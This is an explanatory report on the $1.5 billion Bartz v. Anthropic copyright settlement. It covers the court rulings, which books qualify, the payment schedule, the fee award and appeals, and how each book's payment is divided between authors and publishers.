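# The $1.5 billion Bartz v. Anthropic settlement: terms and structure

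## The lawsuit and which books are covered

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a US copyright class action in which three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, for downloading millions of books from online pirate collections. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book before deductions. The settlement is the largest ever in a copyright class action, and a federal court in California gave it final approval on July 20, 2026. It covers 482,460 books. Whether a particular book is covered depends on how the case narrowed during 2025.

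### What Anthropic copied

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed the suit on August 19, 2024. They brought it as a class action, meaning they sued for themselves and everyone else in the same position. They later added as plaintiffs two companies that Bartz and Johnson had set up to market their books.

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the federal District Court for northern California, describes the copying. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021, he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred to avoid what he called the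 "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic used selections from these files to train the large language models behind Claude. It kept all the files, including books it had decided never to train on. From 2024 it also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

### The fair use ruling of June 2025

Anthropic asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its copying was fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup granted the request in part after considering the purpose of each kind of copy separately.

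Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" because the models used the books to produce new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. He ruled that scanning the bought books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that each digital copy replaced a paper copy Anthropic had paid for and was not shared outside the company.

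Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic argued that downloading the books was only the first step towards training, so if the training was fair use, the downloading should be excused too. Alsup disagreed, because the company had kept the files as a general-purpose library whether or not it trained on them, and because each pirated copy replaced one it could have bought. He added that buying the same book later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

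Only Anthropic had asked for judgment, so Alsup had read the disputed facts in the authors' favor. The authors would have had to prove those facts to a jury at the trial, which he had set for December 1, 2025.

### Why the trial was dangerous

In the District Court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), issued on July 17, Alsup allowed the authors to represent the owners of other books in LibGen and PiLiMi. This kind of certification lets one jury decide the common questions for the whole class, and the result binds every member who does not opt out. Alsup thought that without a class there was "likely" to be "no action at all", since few authors could afford to sue Anthropic alone. He refused to certify a class for Books3, because its files had little more than filenames to identify them, or one for the scanned books, because his fair use ruling had already rejected most of that claim.

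Certification mattered so much because of statutory damages, which US copyright law lets a court award for each work without proof of actual loss. Only the owners of works registered in time can ask for them. In the District Court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup put the minimum at $750 per work for ordinary infringement, or $200 if the copier proves that it reasonably believed its use was fair, and the maximum at $150,000 if the copying was willful.

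Multiplied by the 482,460 works that the parties eventually listed, those figures come to:

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 | about $96 million |
| $750 | about $362 million |
| $150,000 | about $72 billion |

The same finding about Anthropic's state of mind would probably have applied to every book, because the company had offered no evidence that it thought differently about some downloads than about others. A jury that found willfulness could still have awarded far less than the maximum, and Alsup noted that a court could reduce an award that grossly exceeded the evidence. But the potential liability was enormous. When Anthropic opposed class certification, it multiplied $150,000 by five million books, which makes $750 billion, and Law360 quoted a warning of "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages" from a later brief. Those totals assumed a far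 larger class than the one that emerged. Alsup responded at the time that appeals court precedent barred him from refusing to certify a class on the ground that the potential liability was large.

Anthropic asked for an early appeal and for the case to be paused in the meantime. On August 11, Alsup refused to pause it. The appeals court had not ruled on Anthropic's petition when the two sides signed a term sheet on August 25. The authors also had reasons to settle, because Alsup thought their case on the downloading was strong but "not assured", and a loss would have left the whole class with nothing.

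### From agreement to final approval

The parties filed their agreement on September 5, 2025. Alsup withheld approval at a hearing on September 8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that he worried the lawyers would force a deal "down the throat of authors". He wanted a definitive list of works and a better procedure for notices and claims. *Judge Pauses Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the outcome as a denial without prejudice, but the court used the word "postponed". Alsup then asked the parties 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages, and he granted preliminary approval on September 25.

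Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser are Class counsel, the lawyers the court appointed to represent the owners. Their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) is dated March 19, 2026. By then the case had passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who heard the motion on May 14 and granted final approval on July 20.

### The tests for a covered book

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) between the plaintiffs and Anthropic defines the Class as the legal and beneficial owners of the right to copy certain books, usually publishers and authors. A book must meet five criteria to be covered.

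1. It was among the files that Anthropic took from LibGen or PiLiMi. Books3 and the scanned books do not count. One of the plaintiffs' own titles fails here, since Anthropic's only pirated copy of Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* came from Books3.
2. It has an ISBN, the standard number for published books since 1970, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number, which self-published ebooks often carry. Either one usually points to a single edition, and so helps to connect an entry in a pirate catalog with a copyright registration.
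3. Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication. The law presumes that the facts on such a certificate are true, which spares a court from establishing them title by title.
4. The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of first publication. This is the condition for statutory damages.
5. It is on the Works List, a closed list that gives each book's title, author, publisher, ISBN or ASIN, and registration number.

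The agreement uses a single download date, August 10, 2022, for both collections in the fourth test. This helps some owners of LibGen books, because Anthropic took those files in June 2021. An owner who registered one of these books in January 2022 would be too late under the real date but passes under the agreed one.

The fifth test, inclusion on the Works List, overrides the others. Alsup had ordered the list when he certified the class, to serve as evidence at trial and to help send notices. At the settlement stage, he saw that it could also prevent later disputes over whether the owner of an unlisted book that met the first four tests had given up the claim. The definition therefore ends with the rule that "only works included on the Works List are in the Class". The parties also stipulated that every listed book meets the other tests, so its owner has to prove only ownership. An owner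 can therefore search for the title on the settlement website instead of checking the dates.

The Class excludes Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, federal agency personnel, and district court staff, regardless of what they wrote.

### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025) reports that as many as seven million works at first seemed eligible for payment, but most failed the eligibility tests. The seven million figure counts files, and many books appeared several times. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Its engineers had tried to avoid duplicates by taking from PiLiMi only what they lacked from LibGen, but *The Herd* was in both sets of files. Since the law allows one statutory award per work however many copies the infringer makes, those five files could yield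 only one entry on the list and one payment.

The tests removed far more. They excluded empty files, books with neither an ISBN nor an ASIN, and books whose copyright owners had registered them late or not at all. About one work remained for every fifteen files.

Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser estimate that matching catalogs with registrations took thousands of hours. They also argue that the resulting list is nearly complete, because the $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works and Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more titles to the draft list at no extra cost, but did not. This is a party's brief, but the argument has some force, because each added book would have removed one possible lawsuit against Anthropic and only slightly reduced the payments to other owners. However, it assumes that Anthropic looked hard for missing titles. It also applies only to books that meet the tests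 for inclusion, so it doesn't show whether those tests leave out too many people.

### Four invented books

*Low Tide* is covered by the settlement. It came out in March 2015 with an ISBN, and its publisher registered it that May. It was in the LibGen files and is on the Works List.

*The Brass Orchard* was also in LibGen and has an ISBN. It came out in February 2019, but the author did not register it until November 2022. That was within five years of publication, so the book passes the third test. It fails the fourth because the registration came after August 10, 2022 and well over three months after publication. Registration in July 2022 would have met the fourth test.

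*Night Ferry* was published on June 20, 2022, and was in PiLiMi when Anthropic downloaded PiLiMi's files the next month. The publisher registered the book on September 12, after the download but within three months of publication, so it qualifies if it is on the list. Few books can qualify this way. A book registered after August 10 and within three months of publication must have been published after May 10, and someone must have pirated it before Anthropic's download that summer.

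*A Field Guide to Rust* came out in 2017, and its author registered it the same year. It has an ISBN and was in LibGen. The people who compiled the list missed it, perhaps because the pirate catalog had the wrong title. Its author is therefore not in the Class and receives nothing from the settlement, but can still sue Anthropic for statutory damages.

### The owners left out

Many of the people who wrote to the court wanted a wider Class or a longer list. Some had never registered their books, and some were federal employees. Others objected to the treatment of group registrations, in which one registration covers several works. This may be because the Works List uses the registration number as its unique identifier, so several books under one number could count as one. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton, also asked for broader coverage.

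Martínez-Olguín overruled all of these objections in the District Court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She held that people outside the Class have no standing to object to its settlement, and that the registration tests ensure the owner of every covered work can rely on its registration certificate and qualify for statutory damages. Her main reply was that the settlement takes nothing from the owners of unlisted works, who keep their claims even where a work seems to meet every other test.

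The claims that owners keep vary greatly in value. The owner of *A Field Guide to Rust* can seek statutory damages, ordinarily at least $750 and at most $150,000, and might find a lawyer to take the case. The owner of *The Brass Orchard*, or a foreign publisher that never had a reason to register in the United States, can seek only actual damages, which means proving a real loss. Alsup suggested in the *Order on Class Certification* that one measure of that loss might be the price Anthropic later paid for the same book, and Anthropic often bought used copies. The lowest hourly rate the court accepted for Class counsel was $550. Section 412 of the Copyright Act denies late registrants attorney's fees as well as statutory damages, so such an owner would probably lose money by suing, even after winning.

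A second class action could spread the cost, but it would lack most of what made the first one workable, namely registration certificates that a court can presume to be correct and a fixed sum per work that requires no proof of loss. Alsup was writing about owners who had those advantages when he said that without a class there would likely be no action at all. An owner without them has a surviving claim that is close to worthless, unless the book had some unusual commercial value to Anthropic, such as an existing market for licensing it.

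This gap predates the settlement. The registration tests were already part of the class definition that Alsup certified in July 2025, more than a month before the parties made their deal. Even if the case had gone to trial and the jury had awarded the full $150,000 per work, the owners of unregistered books would have received nothing from it.

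## From $1.5 billion to a payment for each book

Each claimed book on the Works List gets an equal share of the Settlement Fund, whether it was a bestseller or an obscure textbook, and its owners divide that share. The fund is the $1.5 billion plus interest, minus what the court allows for lawyers and administration. Each share comes to about $3,127 before interest. Owners began to receive a first payment of $2,203.56 a book in the week of November 23, 2026.

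### How the money comes in

Anthropic pays in four installments. The table sets the timetable in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* beside the deadlines that resulted from it.

| Amount | When it is due | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 5 business days after preliminary approval | October 2, 2025 |
| $300 million | 5 business days after final approval | July 27, 2026 |
| $450 million | 12 months after preliminary approval, or sooner if Anthropic raises enough money | August 19, 2026 |
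| $450 million | 24 months after preliminary approval, or sooner if Anthropic raises enough money | December 20, 2026 |

The two payments of $450 million carry interest from the date of preliminary approval, at the rate on three-month US Treasury bills, compounded monthly. In effect the Class lent Anthropic $900 million at the US government's borrowing rate, which is lower than a young company would normally pay. The owners' protection is that the money comes due early, within 30 days of the closing, if a sale of preferred stock raises at least $5 billion or an initial public offering raises at least $10 billion for Anthropic.

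Anthropic passed both thresholds in 2026. It raised $65 billion from investors in late May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). An early payment was not due until the court approved the settlement, so the 30 days began on July 20 and ended on August 19, five weeks before the ordinary deadline. Class counsel told the court that Anthropic paid $450 million that day, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

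The public offering brought the final $450 million payment forward. The May fundraising had not, because only an event after the August payment could do so. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20 and raised about $91.6 billion for the company, nine times the threshold. The final payment is therefore due by December 20, 2026, instead of September 25, 2027. The agreement counts from the closing, whereas *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) counts from the first day of trading and puts the deadline at around December 19. Anthropic had not yet made the payment when that article appeared on November 28.

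If Anthropic misses a deadline, it has a 30-day grace period. After that it owes interest at the Treasury bill rate plus nine percentage points. On $450 million, the nine points alone add about $110,000 a day. After 90 days, everything it still owes falls due at once, though this matters little now that only one payment remains. Appeals do not excuse Anthropic from paying on time.

The total could also have grown, because Anthropic agreed to pay another $3,000 for each work on the list beyond 500,000. This kept a longer list from reducing the payment for each work. The list stayed below that number, so no extra payment was due.

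None of the money goes back to Anthropic if the settlement stands. The share for an unclaimed book goes to the owners of the other books, as does the money from checks that owners don't cash within 90 days. Any remaining money goes to a charity or similar recipient only if another round of payments would cost more than it distributed.

### What the lawyers asked for and what they got

Class counsel had agreed to ask for no more than 25% of the fund ($375 million) in fees. They first requested 20% ($300 million) and later reduced the request to 12.5% ($187.5 million). In the final approval order, U.S. District Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101,561,111, or about 6.8%.

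Courts in California and the other western states usually start from 25% of the fund when they set a fee like this. Martínez-Olguín thought a percentage would give the lawyers a windfall, because the fund was so large compared with the hours they had worked. She used the "lodestar" method instead, which multiplies hours by hourly rates. Class counsel had worked 22,490.6 hours by December 1, 2025, and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. For all those hours, at rates between $550 and $2,250, the total was $27,082,963, an average of about $790 an hour.

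She then multiplied that figure by 3.75 to reflect the result, the quality of the work, the novelty of the case and the risk that the lawyers would earn nothing. This raised the average rate to about $2,950 an hour. The request for $187.5 million would have needed a multiplier of 6.92, and she noted that multipliers generally fall between 1 and 4.

In July 2025, a judge in the same district had awarded lawyers a much larger share, 20%, of a $1.976 billion settlement over college athletes' pay. But Class counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier in that case was only 3.3 or 3.4. The athletes' lawyers had done much more work for each dollar recovered.

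Paying lawyers by the hour penalizes them for settling quickly, but Martínez-Olguín reasoned that a multiplier above 1 already rewards a swift settlement. She also ordered that 10% of the fee, about $10.2 million, stay in the fund until the parties account for the distribution. If the lawyers work fewer hours than they predicted, she can cut the fee by up to that amount, which would add at most $23 to the payment for each book.

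Under the fee agreement, the lawyers would have received their fees soon after each of Anthropic's deposits. At Alsup's first hearing on the settlement, they promised to wait and collect their fees as the owners were paid.

The other deductions are smaller. The court allowed $2,635,197 for past expenses but refused to reimburse $340,000 that lawyers outside the two appointed firms had contributed. It set aside $18,220,000 for future costs, including the roughly $15 million that JND Legal Administration, the settlement administrator, expected to charge. Class counsel need the court's permission to spend any of this reserve. The three class representatives each requested $50,000 for their work on the case and received $15,000. Martínez-Olguín accepted that they had worked hard, but higher awards usually go to people who risked retaliation by suing, and the three had not shown that they did.

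### The sum for one book

By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works, or 91.3%. This is very high for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* mentions estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part. It helped that JND sent notices that did not bounce to potential owners of 99.5% of the works, that a claim was worth thousands of dollars, and that a publisher could list all its books on one form. Bloomsbury alone had 14,087 titles on the list.

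The calculation, before interest, is as follows:

| | Total | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments | $1,500,000,000 | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 | −$231 |
| Past expenses | −$2,635,197 | −$6 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 | −$41 |
| Awards to class representatives | −$45,000 | −$0.10 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 | $3,127 |

The reduction in fees from $187.5 million to $101.6 million left another $85.9 million in the fund for owners, or about $195 a book. Compared with the original request for $300 million, the gain is about $450 a book.

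The payment for each book also depends on how many books are claimed. If owners had claimed every book on the list, the payment would have been about $2,855. Because 41,970 books went unclaimed, the payment for each claimed book was roughly $272 higher.

### The first payments

In September the court approved a notice for the settlement website that gave November 15 as the target date for payment, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). On October 23 the two sides told the court they now expected to pay in the week of November 23, PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reports.

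Payments began that week. Faisal, citing The Verge, reports that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers by November 26. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) also dates the first payments to that week, and both articles give the amount as $2,203.56 per work.

The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, which JND runs, describes the first installment as about 70% of the total award. The percentage follows from Anthropic's payment schedule. By November the company had paid $1.05 billion, exactly 70% of the $1.5 billion, in payments of $300 million, $300 million and $450 million.

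Seventy percent of $3,127 is $2,189, about $14 less than owners received. Interest probably explains the difference. At an assumed rate of 4%, the $450 million that Anthropic paid in August would have earned about $16 million since preliminary approval, or $37 a book, more than enough to cover the gap.

If $2,203.56 is exactly 70% of the award, the full award is about $3,148. The owners of *Low Tide*, the invented 2015 book that met every test for coverage, would have shared $2,203.56 in November and could then expect about $944 more once Anthropic makes its final payment.

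The number of books JND paid for is less clear. Faisal reports that the first round covered nearly 450,000 works, none of them in dispute. That seems too high, because the court counted 440,490 claimed works in April and JND held back every book whose owners disagreed about their shares. The figure is more likely an updated count of all claimed works, in which case JND paid for fewer. An updated count of 450,000 would also reduce the share before interest to about $3,061, so interest would account for more of the payment.

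### Is about $3,000 a book enough?

About twenty objectors told the court that the settlement was too small, and many pointed to the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 per work. Across the whole list, that maximum would come to $72 billion, and the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would come to $362 million. Anthropic is paying about 2% of the maximum total and about four times the minimum total. Alsup had noted that $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases.

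Both ends of the range are poor guides to what a trial was worth. The settlement comes to $3,109 for each listed work before deductions. If the authors had a 50% chance of winning, a jury would have had to award more than about $6,200 a work, on average, for a trial to be worth more than the settlement. With an 80% chance, the figure falls to about $3,900. These awards would be modest under a law that allows $150,000, particularly against a company that had knowingly used pirate sites, so the objectors' position was not absurd. On paper, even a 2.1% chance of the maximum for every book would be worth as much as the settlement.

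Martínez-Olguín rejected it because a verdict would not have guaranteed payment. The authors could have lost at trial, or lost their class status if Anthropic's pending petition to the appeals court had succeeded. Even a win would have led to years of appeals.

A very large verdict was also a risk for the class, because the constitutional guarantee of due process limits awards that are out of all proportion to the wrong. Statutory damages can exceed that limit when a court multiplies them by hundreds of thousands of works. Martínez-Olguín quoted a warning from an earlier ruling in a privacy case against Facebook that "a multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the class".

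These are good reasons to disregard the $72 billion figure. They are less help in deciding between $3,000 a book and, say, $5,000, because the same risks would have justified either. The judge only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate, not whether it was the best possible, and she could not rewrite it to raise the payment.

She also pointed out that owners had claimed 91.3% of the works and had validly opted out of the settlement for only 1,802. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the alternative for someone with one book on the list was to hire a lawyer and sue Anthropic alone. Many people would take $3,000 over that even if they didn't think it was enough.

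She also listed changes in a defendant's finances among the risks of going to trial, but Anthropic's finances later changed in a way that would have helped the authors. Fifteen months after the two sides signed their term sheet, the company went public, and the $1.5 billion is less than 2% of what it received from the offering. The authors' lawyers could not have counted on that in August 2025.

Much of the wider dissatisfaction concerns the continuing threat from generative AI, for which the case could not compensate writers. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) describes writers who think the payment is small compared with that threat. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who brought the case, told NPR he was proud to have won "a meaningful number" from Anthropic but hesitated to call the outcome an all-out win. The Authors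 Guild (2026), the largest US writers' organization, wrote in September that the settlement "does not come close to remedying the harm" that AI companies have caused to publishing.

That may well be true, but Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use. The remaining claim concerned pirated copies, and the payment looks generous for that claim. Deven Desai, a law professor at Georgia Tech, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". The settlement costs the company more than 150 times that price for each listed book.

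In its statement, the Authors Guild also called this the largest copyright settlement in history, and no larger copyright recovery was known as of late November 2026.

### The appeals

Three appeals followed final approval. Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees, and one from a Class member who objects to the settlement itself.

The court had not appointed the firms to represent the Class, but they had worked on the settlement. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak served as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel", and Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard was one of two firms in the equivalent role for authors. They belonged to a working group that advised on the claims process and on handling books with several owners. Alsup had been wary of what he called "add-on" lawyers, and Martínez-Olguín followed his earlier ruling and awarded them nothing.

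Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms are asking the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to overturn their exclusion. Writer Beware dates the appeal by the publishers' lawyers to August 19, the last day for appeals, and reported CDAS's appeal a day later. At least one term of the settlement agreement supports the firms. If an appeals court reduces the fees, the coordination lawyers must repay money along with Class counsel, which makes sense only if the drafters expected them to receive some.

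Owners have little at stake in this dispute. CDAS has said it does not want to change the total fee, so any money it wins would come from Class counsel. If the publishers' lawyers won an additional award from the fund, each $1 million would reduce the payment for each book by about $2.27.

The third appeal could have mattered much more. Writer Beware reports that a Class member whose objection the judge had overruled filed it on August 31, twelve days after the deadline. She objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. According to a notice on the court's docket, the appeal was not in the proper form and she should refile it.

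There was no public sign of a ruling on any of the three appeals by late November 2026. But the agreement schedules payments to owners after the Effective Date, which cannot occur while an appeal against the settlement itself is pending, though disputes over fees alone do not delay it. JND began paying in November, which suggests that the Class member's appeal was no longer pending, either because she never refiled it or because the court had disposed of it.

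## How each book's payment is divided between authors and publishers

Many books have more than one rights owner, and the owners share a single payment of about $3,127 per book. For a novel or other general book still under contract, the author and the publisher normally get half each. Textbook authors and publishers divide the money according to their contracts, which often give the author much less. An author who holds all the rights keeps the whole payment.

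### Why one book can have several owners

The Class includes both legal and beneficial owners. The Authors Guild explains in its settlement guide that when an author grants a publisher the exclusive right to publish a book in return for royalties, the publisher becomes the legal owner of that right and the author, who still earns money from it, becomes the beneficial owner. The same applies when an author signs over the entire copyright but keeps a royalty. If the rights later revert to the author, as they often do when a book goes out of print, the author becomes the legal owner again.

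The settlement agreement of September 2025 left it to a working group of author and publisher representatives and a mediator to decide how these owners should divide a payment. Anthropic owed the same sum for a book no matter who owned it, and the division depended on contracts Anthropic had never signed. In the District Court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval*, Alsup called agreements between owners "largely collateral" to the case.

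At the September 8 hearing, Alsup had suggested that all of a book's owners sign a single claim form. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) argued against this on the grounds that many authors would not know how to reach their publisher or co-author, and one owner who didn't respond could block the others' claims.

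The lawyers proposed separate forms instead, with a standard split that any owner could reject. They consulted the three plaintiffs, the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers. The Guild read scores of publishing contracts to find out which terms were common.

### From the claim form to the split

The rules are in the *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), which the lawyers filed on September 22 as docket 401-1. Owners had until March 30, 2026 to file a claim form. For each book, the claimant had to say whether anyone else owned a share. If so, the claimant gave the other owners' contact details and said how to divide the money. JND then told the other owners about the claim and combined the forms for each book.

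For trade books (those sold to the general public) and university press books, the default split gives half to the author and half to the publisher. Co-authors divide the authors' half equally, and co-publishers divide the publishers' half the same way. If every claimant chooses the default, nobody has to produce a contract. A claimant who wants a different split must state a percentage and support it with documents. Hachette Book Group's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* tells Hachette authors that the company intends to accept the default in most cases.

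Education works, mainly textbooks and professional books from educational publishers, have no default split. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser explain that contracts for these books usually don't cover money from lawsuits, and that authors' and publishers' groups could not agree on a standard split. Each claimant states in good faith what share the contract supports.

A sole owner receives 100% of a book's payment. Sole owners include self-published authors who wrote alone, authors whose rights have reverted to them, and publishers that commissioned a book as a "work made for hire", which the law treats as the publisher's own creation.

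The Plan of Allocation sets no date by which rights must have reverted to the author, but the Authors Guild thinks the date matters. It believes an author whose rights reverted before August 10, 2022, the agreed download date, should normally receive the full payment. If they reverted later, the publisher may have a valid claim to half because it owned the rights when Anthropic copied the book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) objects that authors learned of this only in September 2026, long after filing their claims.

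Here is how the rules divide $3,127, about 70% of which was due in the first installment:

| Book | Publisher receives | Each author receives |
|---|---|---|
| Trade novel with one author | $1,563.50 | $1,563.50 |
| Self-published book | nothing | $3,127.00 |
| Trade novel with two co-authors | $1,563.50 | $781.75 |
| Textbook with a 10% royalty | $2,814.30 | $312.70 |

The textbook example assumes that both sides agree to use the royalty rate as the author's share. Publishers have reason to propose it, since it may be the only percentage in the contract. But a royalty divides income from sales, and the publisher has to use some of that income to print and distribute the book. The publisher has no such costs to cover from the settlement money, so a textbook author has grounds to ask for more.

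For an author with a 10% royalty, classifying a book as an education work changes the payment by about $1,250. Writer Beware has heard from authors at Wiley and Pearson whose publishers claimed between 75% and 90%. One reader who writes for Wiley's *For Dummies* series said the company counts those books as education works, although ordinary bookstores sell them. The Plan of Allocation refers to works "distributed for and through educational and professional markets". That wording favors the *For Dummies* author, but the plan also defines an education work by its publisher, and Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser named Wiley as an education publisher in their brief. They also wrote that such publishers sell instructional books to consumers.

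### When an owner files no claim

An owner who does nothing can still be paid if a co-owner files. Suppose the publisher of *Low Tide*, the invented novel from 2015, claimed half and the author never replied to JND. JND would still send the author a check for the other half. If the author did not cash it within 60 days, JND would look for a better address and try again. The author would have until January 20, 2028, 18 months after final approval, to collect the money. After that, it would go to the publisher.

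The publishers' lawyers proposed this arrangement. It protects authors who missed the notices, but their share depends on the co-owner's form. If a publisher wrongly described itself as the sole owner, the author would get nothing. Under the Plan of Allocation, people who missed the claims deadline cannot challenge the split, though JND had to notify every owner it knew of and give them at least 70 days to file.

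If JND cannot identify an owner, it pays the others and holds the missing share until it finds that owner. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal* explains that this is why some claimants see percentages that add up to less than 100%.

### How owners settle disagreements

In September 2026, JND asked claimants to check their books on this portal, which shows the percentage each claimant has requested. Claimants could accept the split, choose the default, propose other percentages or withdraw. They could also mark a listed person as a duplicate or as someone with no rights in the book. They had 30 days to resolve any differences, and JND later extended this period to 60 days.

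On November 13, JND told owners which of their books it had scheduled for payment. Owners who disagreed with a split had to dispute it by November 20, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. If one owner disputed a split, the book was removed from the first round of payments for all its owners, but they remain eligible for a later payment.

Owners of a disputed book are supposed to talk to each other first, with JND's help. If they can't agree, they can ask the Special Master, a neutral court-appointed lawyer, to decide. Alsup initially chose Naomi Jane Gray, but the court later appointed Theodore K. Cheng. He reads the contracts in confidence, and his decision is final. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser told the court that the Special Master would decide each dispute within 30 days of receiving it.

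Because decisions cannot be appealed, a wrong one stands. But an appeal would cost far more than the $3,127 at stake, and publishers could afford one more easily than authors. Authors' organizations told the court that full-time authors earn an average of $10,000 a year from their books.

The number of works held back was not public in early December 2026. The Authors Guild expected JND to pay in December for books with simple errors and for books where only the publishers disagreed with each other. Books whose owners have a real disagreement will take longer.

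### What went wrong

Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser had predicted that owners would have "few, if any" disputes they could not settle informally. It is too early to know whether they were right, but a great many claims conflicted. Writer Beware received reports of publishers claiming half or all of the money for books whose rights had reverted, or 100% for books still in print. Its lists include dozens of publishers, among them most of the largest.

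Many of these claims were mistakes. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form, and HarperCollins corrected claims on Harlequin titles whose rights had reverted to their authors. On September 10, JND told the affected authors that certain publishers had meant to choose the default and that it was updating their claims. Literary agencies also appeared as claimants, although agents do not own the books they sell, and several agencies said they had never filed a claim. Some authors found that strangers had claimed their books.

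Writer Beware's reports come from authors who chose to write in, so they show what kinds of error occurred but not how often. The problems with the portal are easier to confirm. Authors entered corrections but later found the old percentages still there, because JND had to review every change by hand. Claimants learned this only later. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained in October that seven books were still marked as disputed even though author and publisher had both submitted the same split. A delay like this could make an owner miss the first round of payments, but the owner would not lose the money.

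### The argument over the publishers' half

Writer Beware calls publishers the big winners and describes the equal split as a sore point with authors, many of whom think piracy and AI training hurt them most. It gives the example of Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 listed titles. Research Information's *Bloomsbury to share in $1.5bn Anthropic AI copyright settlement* reports that the company expects to share the money equally with its authors. Half of the payments for all those titles would be about $22 million.

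Bloomsbury announced on December 7 that it had received a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Half of the first installment for all 14,087 titles would have been about $15.5 million. Disputed books, unclaimed books and books whose rights have reverted may account for some of the gap.

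Bloomsbury's total is little evidence of whether the split is fair. It is large because the company publishes so many books, and under an equal split its authors together receive as much as it does.

Authors have a better argument in the history of the case. The plaintiffs originally proposed a class of authors only, and publishers became Class members only in July 2025, about a month before the deal. Some publishing contracts give the entire recovery to whichever party sues alone. The publishers' lawyers answer that they helped prepare for trial and made the Works List about 20% longer, which would mean roughly 80,000 more books. Those lawyers had an interest in saying so because they wanted a share of the fees.

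The main defense of the equal split is that most of these authors had already agreed to it in their contracts. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser told the court that trade and university press contracts normally divide the net proceeds of infringement suits equally, and that the plaintiffs' own contracts do so. The Authors Guild, which has no reason to favor publishers, supported the default after its own review. An author with such a contract might have owed the publisher half of any recovery even if the settlement had excluded publishers. Anthropic would probably also have paid less for a settlement that left every publisher free to sue.

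Half is also far more than authors usually receive from sales. One author told Writer Beware that a publisher had claimed 90% to 92.5% of the payments, leaving the author 7.5% to 10%, the same as the royalty rates. If trade publishers had divided the settlement this way, an author with a 10% royalty would receive about $313 instead of $1,563.50.

The case for an equal split is weaker when a trade contract does not mention lawsuits, because the author never agreed to share the proceeds. The author can reject the default and ask for more than half. But the publisher could then cite the royalty rate to ask for more too, so many authors would be wise to accept half.

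This argument took place mostly outside the court. Only two objectors challenged the Plan of Allocation, and neither opposed the equal split. They argued that the dispute process should include authors' agents and that Cheng would favor publishers. Martínez-Olguín replied in the District Court's *Order Granting Final Approval* that the court had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts of interest. She overruled both objections without separately discussing the role of agents.

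## Which claims are given up and which files are destroyed

In return for the money, the owners of a listed book give up their claims over how Anthropic obtained and used the book up to August 25, 2025. They keep their claims over later conduct and over anything Claude writes. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, but it keeps its scanned books and its models.

### What the release covers

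The release in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, a promise never to sue over certain claims, applies only to books on the Works List. An author with one listed novel and one unlisted novel therefore gives up claims over only the listed one.

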